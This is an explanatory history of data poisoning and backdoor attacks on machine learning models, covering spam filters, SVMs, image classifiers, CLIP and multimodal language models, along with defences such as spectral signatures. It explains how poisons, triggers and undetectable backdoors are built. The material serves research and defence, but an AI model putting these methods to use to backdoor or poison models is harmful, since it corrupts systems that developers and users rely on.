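$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of those that contain the word. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.68. The same attack would raise the score of a very common word, found in 2,500 legitimate and 500 spam messages, only from 0.17 to 0.19. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, and one long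 message can contain tens of thousands of them.

Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

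A focused attack needs far fewer words. The attacker guesses the words in one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, that tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares their accuracy on mail whose labels are known. The defender repeats this with several random samples and discards the message if it causes significantly more errors.

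*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tested the defence on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1% of the training data. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes classified correctly. An attack message containing every possible word is impractical to send, but the researchers could simulate it.

| Words in the attack messages | Without the defence | With the defence |
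|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |

The defence caught every one of these attack messages. It also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam, which explains the two-point loss when there was no attack. Spam detection nevertheless improved from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary spam confuses the filter. The larger drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long in an unoptimised version. Barreno and colleagues also warned that the defence might slow learning by rejecting a new type of spam that a user had correctly labelled.

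Focused attacks mostly got past this defence. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, the defence removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still failed to classify 79% of the targets as legitimate. Each attack is aimed at one future email, and the mail used for testing may contain nothing like it. Any defence that relies on average accuracy will have this problem with targeted attacks.

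### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Word scores in SpamBayes don't affect one another, so an attacker who wants to block legitimate mail can simply add more words. In most models the training examples interact, and the attacker has to search for damaging ones. Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poison, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

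The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the learner minimises its loss on all the data it receives. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the trained model's loss on a separate validation set. Testing poison by brute force would mean retraining the model for each candidate, so the attacker would rather know in which direction a small change to a poisoned example will shift the trained model.

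In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) found a way to calculate that direction for support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves a wide margin on either side. It gives an input $x$ the score $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b$, where $y_j$ is the label of training example $j$ (+1 or −1), $K$ measures similarity, and training sets the weights $\alpha_j$ and the offset $b$. Examples well outside the margin get a weight of zero, so they have no effect on the boundary.

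At the solution, every example exactly on the margin has a score of +1 or −1, matching its label. If the attacker moves a poisoned example $x_c$ slightly, the weights and offset must adjust to keep these equalities true. Writing $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, the adjustments satisfy

$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\, d\alpha_j + \alpha_c\, dQ_{ic} + y_i\, db = 0 \ \text{ for each margin example } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j\, d\alpha_j = 0.$$

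These are linear equations with as many unknowns as equations, so the attacker can solve them to find how the whole model responds. The chain rule then gives the effect on validation loss. The attacker moves the poisoned example a short distance in the direction that increases this loss, updates the solution and repeats. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same examples remain on the margin.

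Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only 100 training images. In their example runs, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a mislabelled digit. Altering the image through the search did far more damage than the wrong label alone, and made the digit look more like its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter. Results varied a lot between runs, as expected with so few images.

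The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and chose the label of the poisoned image. Biggio and colleagues considered the need to control labels an important practical limitation, since a spammer can send any message but can't make its recipient label it legitimate. Attackers also have to turn the computed numbers back into a real object, which is simple for an image and harder for an email.

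### Influence functions for trained models

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, extended this kind of calculation to many other models by adapting Hampel's influence function. They asked how the loss on a test example would change if one training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

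The rightmost factor, $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$, measures how strongly the training example $z$ pushes the parameters, and is large for examples the model fits badly. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters in each direction, so its inverse makes the influence large where the constraint is weak. The leftmost factor measures how much a change in the parameters affects the loss on the test example. Removing $z$ from $n$ training examples changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

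For example, suppose a regression with one parameter predicts $\theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$, and the average of $x^2$ over its 1,000 training examples is 4. A training example at $x=10$ lies 3 above the fitted line, and a test example at $x=2$ lies 0.5 above it. The gradient of the loss is $-30$ for the training example and $-1$ for the test example, and the inverse of $H$ is $1/4$. The influence is minus the product of these three numbers, or $-7.5$. The formula therefore predicts that deleting the training example will raise the test loss by 0.0075. When the line is refitted without that example, the test loss rises by 0.0078.

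The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Deep networks violate this assumption because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss surface may curve downwards in some directions, where $H$ no longer describes resistance. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$, so the formula describes a nearby, better-behaved problem instead of the network's own. On a small network with 2,616 parameters, their predicted changes still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, but they measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing network without the deleted example rather than retraining from scratch. Existing methods did far worse in Ilyas and Engstrom's larger CIFAR-10 experiment.

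The formula also estimates the effect of only a slight change in weight. Koh and Liang left open how to handle larger changes, such as removing all the patients from one hospital.

They also used influence to choose changes to training images that were invisible and left the labels correct. Their classifier distinguished dogs from fish using a large pretrained network. They retrained only its top layer, so the convexity assumption held. The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57% of those 591, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction, and altering ten was enough for all but one. Altering ambiguous training images, such as one showing both a dog and a fish, was especially effective because the model already fitted them badly.

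The same calculation can trace errors caused by skewed sampling. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a set of hospital records. Three of the four who remained had been readmitted. A model trained on these records misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. For a misjudged child, however, the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient.

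### Bounding the worst attack

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage from any attack. Their defender discards every example outside an allowed region $F$, then trains a model with a convex loss $\ell$ on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds $\varepsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones. The resulting test loss is at most about

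$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

This is true because, for any fixed model $\theta$, the expression in brackets is the total loss when every poisoned example is the worst one the filter allows. No poison that passes the filter can push that model's total loss higher. Training minimises total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the expression either. Its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed its total, because no example has a negative loss. If some model has a clean loss of 0.03 and loses at most 0.2 on any allowed example, poison equal to 30% of the clean data cannot push the trained model's clean loss above 0.09.

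The limit is approximate because it uses training loss in place of test loss and assumes that the filter does little harm to the clean data. The defender also needs clean data to compute it, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommended it for comparing defences at the design stage. The method also produces a candidate attack by repeatedly adding the allowed example that the current model handles worst and then adjusting the model.

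The filter in their main experiments removed examples too far from the true centre of their class. With this filter, attacks did little damage on two image datasets (MNIST ones and sevens, and the dogs and fish from Koh and Liang). Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the calculated limits were 7% and 10%. But on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%.

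The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, and the centres of the two classes were close together. An attacker could therefore change many features without moving a review suspiciously far from its class. The digit images had only 784 pixels each and well-separated classes, which left little room for harmful examples inside the allowed region.

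The good results for dogs and fish are consistent with Koh and Liang's attack on the same images. Flipping one prediction out of 600 adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, so a targeted attack can succeed without pushing the average error above its limit.

The filter also relied on the true class centres, which a real defender doesn't know. When the defender estimated them from the poisoned data, the error on ones and sevens reached 40% with 30% poison. The poisoned examples shifted the estimated centres and the allowed region around them, so the filter accepted examples it should have removed. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets remained safe. The following year, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* developed attacks to get past a wider range of such filters.

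### Attempts on deployed systems

Most of the word-padded spam that people received before 2018 was evasion, because its senders did not need the filter to learn anything. Such spam can still poison a filter as a side effect if users report it. People disputed how much this mattered, and Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters downplayed the problem while their competitors emphasised it. A 2005 study by Lowd and Meek, which Graham-Cumming summarises, found that retraining stopped the attacks they tested even when the new training data contained the attackers' words.

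The campaigns against Gmail that NIST describes were attempts at poisoning in the strict sense, because the attackers sent mail to change how the filter would treat later messages. The experiments on SpamBayes were also poisoning, but the researchers ran them on an archive of old email, so no user lost any mail.

Tay is harder to classify. The chatbot's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users got it to post racist messages. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas case study, says made this easier. Users poisoned Tay if it stored their phrases and used them in conversations with other people, but were only misusing a feature if it just echoed what they typed. PCWorld reported that many observers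 believed it did both. Microsoft's apology blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't explain how the attack worked.

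## 2017–2021: Backdoors and correctly labelled poison in image models

By 2017 deep neural networks had overtaken older methods in most image recognition. A deep network passes an image through layers containing millions of weights, which are adjusted during training. With so many weights, a network can fit almost any labels in its training data, including wrong ones. An attacker can therefore teach it a rule that affects only a few images, such as treating any sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign, while it still classifies other images correctly.

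Even a linear classifier, which scores each digit by adding up weighted pixel values, can learn a crude backdoor. The bottom right corner of MNIST digit images is always dark, so the weights on a pixel there don't affect the scores of ordinary images. Making that pixel bright adds a fixed amount $v_c$ to the score for each digit $c$. If $v_7$ is large enough, the classifier labels every image with that pixel bright as a 7, while its accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

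However, the linear classifier cannot learn to classify each marked digit as the next one up, with 9 wrapping round to 0. To turn a 0 into a 1, the pixel must add more to the score for 1 than to the score for 0, so $v_1 - v_0 > 0$. Likewise $v_2 - v_1 > 0$, and so on round to $v_0 - v_9 > 0$. These ten differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Only a model whose response to the trigger depends on the rest of the image can learn this rule.

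### Stickers on road signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small deep network to follow this next-digit rule. The network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of images containing the trigger. Its error on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. Some filters in its first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

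The attacker in these experiments is an outside firm hired to train the network. It can add mislabelled images or change the training settings, but it must use the customer's network design.

Gu and colleagues then attacked a road-sign detector trained on 8,612 US traffic images. They added copies of stop-sign images in which the sign had a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and labelled these signs as speed-limit signs. They tried three sticker designs.

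| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably have accepted all three backdoored networks. Checking each type of sign separately might have revealed the 12-point drop on speed-limit signs in the network with the bomb trigger. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but one photograph is little evidence of how reliably this would work from a moving car.

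The backdoored US network misclassified any sign with a sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived when a second user retrained the network's last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy on stickered Swedish signs was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. The attacker could lower this accuracy to 45.1% by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker before releasing the US network. But this also lowered accuracy on clean Swedish signs to 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the network without the backdoor.

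### A backdoor from 57 photographs

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker than a trainer who controls everything. This attacker sees neither the model nor its training data and can only slip in a few labelled images, perhaps as an insider on the team that collects them. The researchers tested such attacks on a face-recognition network, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

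The smallest attack used five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled as someone else. In all ten trials, the trained network misidentified the original photograph and every new noisy copy. A broader attack used purple sunglasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would be identified as the chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, and other glasses did not activate the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poison.

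The 57 poisoned images were less diluted than their share of the dataset, about 0.01%, suggests. The dataset held fewer than 470 images per person on average, so 57 extra ones would be about a tenth of a typical person's images. Chen and colleagues also balanced their training by drawing 90 images of each person in every pass, so the network would have seen about ten poisoned images per pass, however many other people were in the dataset.

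The number of poisoned images needed depended on the trigger. Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images so that a human checker would be unlikely to notice them. For the purple sunglasses, 57 images were still enough, but the same number gave a success rate of only 7% for large black-framed reading glasses. It took 577 images to exceed 90% with every pattern they tried. They also photographed five friends wearing real glasses. For two of them, 40 poisoned images made the sunglasses work in every photograph, but for the others even 200 did not.

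### Poison with the right label

Both of these attacks depend on wrong labels, which a careful checker could catch. Koh and Liang had already changed single predictions by invisibly altering correctly labelled training images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a simpler way to make such clean-label poison. Others later called this method feature collision.

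The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier. It receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the image. Two pictures can look quite different to a person and still have similar features. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a fish, $t$, as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph $b$ and looks for an image $x$ that minimises

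$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ computes the features. The first term brings the image's features close to those of the fish, and the second keeps it looking like the original dog. A human checker will correctly label the resulting poison $p$ as a dog.

If the developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one, that layer must learn to call $p$ a dog. Let $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$ be its score, positive for dogs and negative for fish. Then

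$$s(t) \ge s(p) - \|w\|\,\|f(t) - f(p)\|.$$

The closer the fish's features are to the poison's, the harder it is for the classifier to give the two images different labels. The fish is not in the training data, so training does not correct the classifier if it mislabels the fish.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with 1,099 different target images, each time adding one poisoned image to about 1,800 clean ones. Every attack succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The setup was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every label exactly. Shafahi and colleagues did not expect a perfect success rate in general.

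When the developer trains all the layers, $f$ changes too. In a test with airplanes as targets and frogs as poison, training adjusted the early layers until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again. The airplane kept its own features and was still classified correctly. To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 different poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time with a bird as the target and dogs as poison. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on airplanes that were already hard for the network to classify. The network was small, started from pretrained weights and classified only 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

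Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make correctly labelled poison work on networks the attacker had never seen. The convex polytope method surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear last layer then gives the target the same weighted average of their scores, so if all the poisoned images score positive, the target must too.

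### Matching the gradient

Neither approach was designed for a network trained from scratch, whose features don't exist when training starts. *MetaPoison* (2020) achieved clean-label poisoning in this setting by simulating a few steps of the victim's training, but this took a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching, which needs much less computation and works on the training steps instead of the features.

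In each step, the training algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ by $-\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the network's loss on the target image when its label is the one the attacker wants. After a small step,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot g.$$

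If the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive, and ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. An attacker who could add the mislabelled target image to the training data would get this effect directly. Geiping and colleagues instead made small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient pointed in the same direction as the mislabelled target's.

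The attacker needs the gradients to stay aligned throughout training, but calculates the poison using only one network, already trained on clean data. No theorem guarantees that the alignment will carry over to a new network with different starting weights. In the experiments, the gradients stayed positively aligned throughout the victim's training, whereas on clean data they soon pointed in opposing directions.

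On CIFAR-10, the attack altered 1% of the training images and succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network. These tests used ten target images and eight newly trained networks for each. The attacker knew the network's design but not its starting weights or the order of its data. Developers commonly crop and flip training images at random. In one comparison, this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker accounted for these changes while making the poison.

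Geiping and colleagues also attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They altered 0.05% of the images, or more than 500, by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, and the network gave one target photograph the attacker's label 80% of the time. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect, they altered 0.1% of the images and allowed larger changes. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. Training with differential privacy, which limits each example's effect and adds noise, reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10, but getting the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

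### The attacks under common conditions

These success rates came from different networks, datasets and limits on the attacker, so it was unclear which attack was strongest. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced several attacks in roughly their original settings, then ran them under the same rules on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter each pixel by at most 8 levels, the image pairs were random, and the developer used standard training practices. The attacker poisoned 25 of 2,500 images in the tests with fixed early layers and 500 of 50,000 in training from scratch.

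| Attack | Original setting, rerun | Fixed layers, network known | Fixed layers, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

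Bullseye polytope is a later variant of convex polytope. The last two attacks plant a backdoor without changing labels, and the hidden-trigger attack also uses feature collision to keep the trigger out of the training images.

Schwarzschild and colleagues traced much of the decline to ordinary choices in the original experiments. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right was alone enough to reduce feature collision's success rate to 7%, a serious problem for an attacker trying to hide a physical object that a camera will see from many angles. Some experiments had used only one pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes. Others had used the same images for the network's original training and the later poisoned training, which a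 developer adapting a network to a new task would not do. Some of the supposedly clean poison images were visibly distorted, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

After this, a figure like 92% could no longer be taken as a measure of how dangerous feature collision was, because it came from one attack on one small network under favourable conditions. Zhu's method was designed for unknown networks, but it did no better against them than feature collision. However, the benchmark gave the attacker only one network to work from, while the original experiments had used several.

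Schwarzschild and colleagues also held the poison rate at 1% while changing the size of the dataset. Success rates changed, with no consistent trend across attacks, so two attacks that each poison 1% of the data are not necessarily comparable.

Some attacks still worked well. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the fixed layers, which is realistic because many developers reuse public networks. Gradient matching succeeded about a quarter of the time against networks trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test backdoors with wrong labels, such as those in *BadNets* or the face-recognition experiments, so their results give no reason to doubt those figures.

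### Captions as labels

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a new kind of model trained on images and captions scraped from the web without human review. Whoever posts an image usually writes its caption too, so an attacker can pair any picture with any text. For this kind of model, researchers could no longer assume that attackers would struggle to control labels because someone would check them.

CLIP has one network $f$ for images and another, $g$, for text. Training makes the product $f(\text{image}) \cdot g(\text{caption})$ large for matching pairs and small for others. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each possible class and picks the one that best matches the image. The user may never train a classifier and so have no labelled dataset to inspect.

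Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned an open-source version of this system by pairing a target image with captions about the wrong subject. This is less direct than changing a label, because training can improve the match by adjusting either the image network or the text network. If training adjusted only the text network, the image would keep its correct representation. Varied captions make this less likely, because changing the representation of one image is easier than changing the representations of many different sentences.

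Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million made the model put the target image in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. At the same poisoning rate, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Each figure comes from only 32 trained models, so the difference could partly be chance. Both attacks required the exact target photograph.

A backdoor required more poisoned data. With a small patch as the trigger and 300 poisoned pairs (0.01% of the smaller dataset), the model assigned images carrying the patch to the attacker's class about half the time. The model had learned the patch as a strong feature, so two unrelated images that both carried it had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly in any of the poisoned models.

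Carlini and Terzis compared their poisoning rates with those of earlier clean-label backdoors, which needed about 1% of the training data. Their rates were a hundred to ten thousand times lower, but they had dropped the requirement that labels look right, so the figures are for different problems.

Later work has kept the basic approach and changed the trigger or the kind of model. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes triggers that attackers optimise to shift the model's internal representation, as well as versions for training spread across many computers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, survey attacks on systems that answer questions about images. Shadowcast poisons training data so that a model describes one concept when shown another. BadVision alters only the image network, so a language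 model connected to it receives false information about the image. Another attack splits its trigger between the image and the text, which makes it harder to find by searching either alone. The success rates from 2017 to 2021 came from much smaller systems and shouldn't be read as estimates for these newer ones, but later studies have repeatedly found the weakness that Carlini and Terzis identified.

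### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Most of these attackers could only supply data, and the poisoned examples leave traces that a defender might find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest trainer could hide. Their example is a bank that hires a firm to build a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

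Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a component that checks the fine details of each application for a valid signature. If it finds one, it reverses the classifier's decision; otherwise the decision stands. Testing the model won't reveal the backdoor, because finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. Seeing some backdoored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. But a bank that can read the model's code might notice the extra component.

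The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple networks that rely on randomly chosen features, not for the deep networks in general use. The firm runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution with a secret structure. If a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell this distribution from the proper one.

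Neither construction needs poisoned data, because the attacker controls the training. To guard against these backdoors, the customer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer used them correctly, though such proofs take far more computation than the training. The customer could also add noise to each input before classifying it, which can disrupt the secret change if the customer knows roughly how large that change is.

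Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning could not achieve the same secrecy, because statistical methods can often find the traces it leaves. Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose $m$ labelled examples are enough to train a model that responds to new triggered inputs but not to others. A defender with $m$ such examples could then learn the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

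Kaneko tested this on language models using two secret rules. Attackers planted the easier rule with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Both did no better than chance on the harder rule, even though the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

The proof assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs and knows which ones they are, but someone checking a suspicious model usually has neither the inputs nor that knowledge. The proof also covers only poison that carries the secret through its labels. It does not cover attacks that optimise the inputs themselves, as in gradient matching, although Kaneko knew of no poisoning attack that had used input optimisation to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to recover.

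## 2018–2026: Finding and removing poisoned examples before training

A person checking a training set will probably miss one altered pixel in a photograph, but a network that has learned to treat that pixel as a trigger responds to it strongly, which can reveal the poisoned examples. Several data sanitisation methods therefore train a first network on the suspect data, examine how it represents each example, delete the suspicious ones and train again.

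### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label, record the features that a late layer computes for each, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these features spread the most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along $v$.
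5. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected. Do the same for every label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

To see why this can work, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled "bird" are really planes with a trigger added. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned images. The covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction, is then

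$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds spread only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest spread lies close to $\Delta$, and the poisoned images sit far out along it. In one experiment, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

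Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups are separable in this way if neither has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and the difference $\Delta$ between their averages satisfies $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the class. The condition is harder to meet when the attacker uses less poison, because the averages must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5$\sigma$ apart when 1% is.

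The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images per class and triggers as small as one pixel. With 250 mislabelled images in the bird class, one backdoor made the network give the attacker's label to 74% of triggered test images. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but after retraining that rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. In most other runs the filter missed fewer than ten poisoned images. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because a one-pixel change is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between photographs. Training amplifies the pixel's signal because the pixel predicts the label well.

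The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the procedure deletes images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the defender expects up to 500 poisoned images, it deletes 7,500 of about 50,500, and at least 7,000 of those are clean. Even so, accuracy barely changed. The method also requires a full training run on the suspect data first, which is affordable for a small image classifier but very expensive for a large language model.

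### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used a different observation, that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a genuine speed-limit sign correctly based on the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a stickered stop sign the same label based on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. This difference should appear in the output of the last hidden layer. Activation clustering compresses that output to ten numbers per image and divides the images in each class into two clusters.

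The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender must decide whether either one is poison. The most reliable test in these experiments was to retrain without one cluster and have the new network classify the removed images. For poisoned digits, it assigned 90–98% of them to their original class. Checking for one unusually small cluster takes less computation, but some clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30.

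When 10% of each digit class was poisoned, Chen and colleagues separated almost all the poisoned images from the clean ones by clustering the network's activations. Clustering raw pixels sorted only 59% of images correctly. Clustering activations also made no errors on traffic signs when at least 15% of the class was poisoned, or on film reviews when 10% was. Chen and colleagues then repaired the digit network by restoring the poisoned images' original labels and continuing training for 14 passes, compared with 80 for full retraining.

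These poisoned examples all came from one class and were labelled as another. Correctly labelled poison can remove the contrast that both methods depend on. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the defender knowing which class to examine. The filter flagged 135 images, and in most tests none of them was poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones. The poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than many clean ones.

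In a feature-collision attack, a poisoned photograph labelled "dog" might lie near photographs of fish in feature space, so its label disagrees with its neighbours' labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence against this kind of attack.

Removing only some of the poisoned examples may not disable a backdoor. *Just Rotate it* (2022) used a rotation of the object as the trigger. Spectral signatures removed about 75% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor still worked about 42% of the time. The method has remained in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% poison.

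### Amplifying a faint signature

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found a range of poisoned-image counts at which an attack succeeded despite the spectral signatures filter. On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel trigger needed about 64 poisoned images to have any effect, and the filter removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more. Between 64 and 256, it deleted clean images instead, and retraining on the remaining data made the backdoor stronger than with no defence. Tran and colleagues had got better results from the filter with 250 poisoned images, so the range evidently depends on the network and the trigger.

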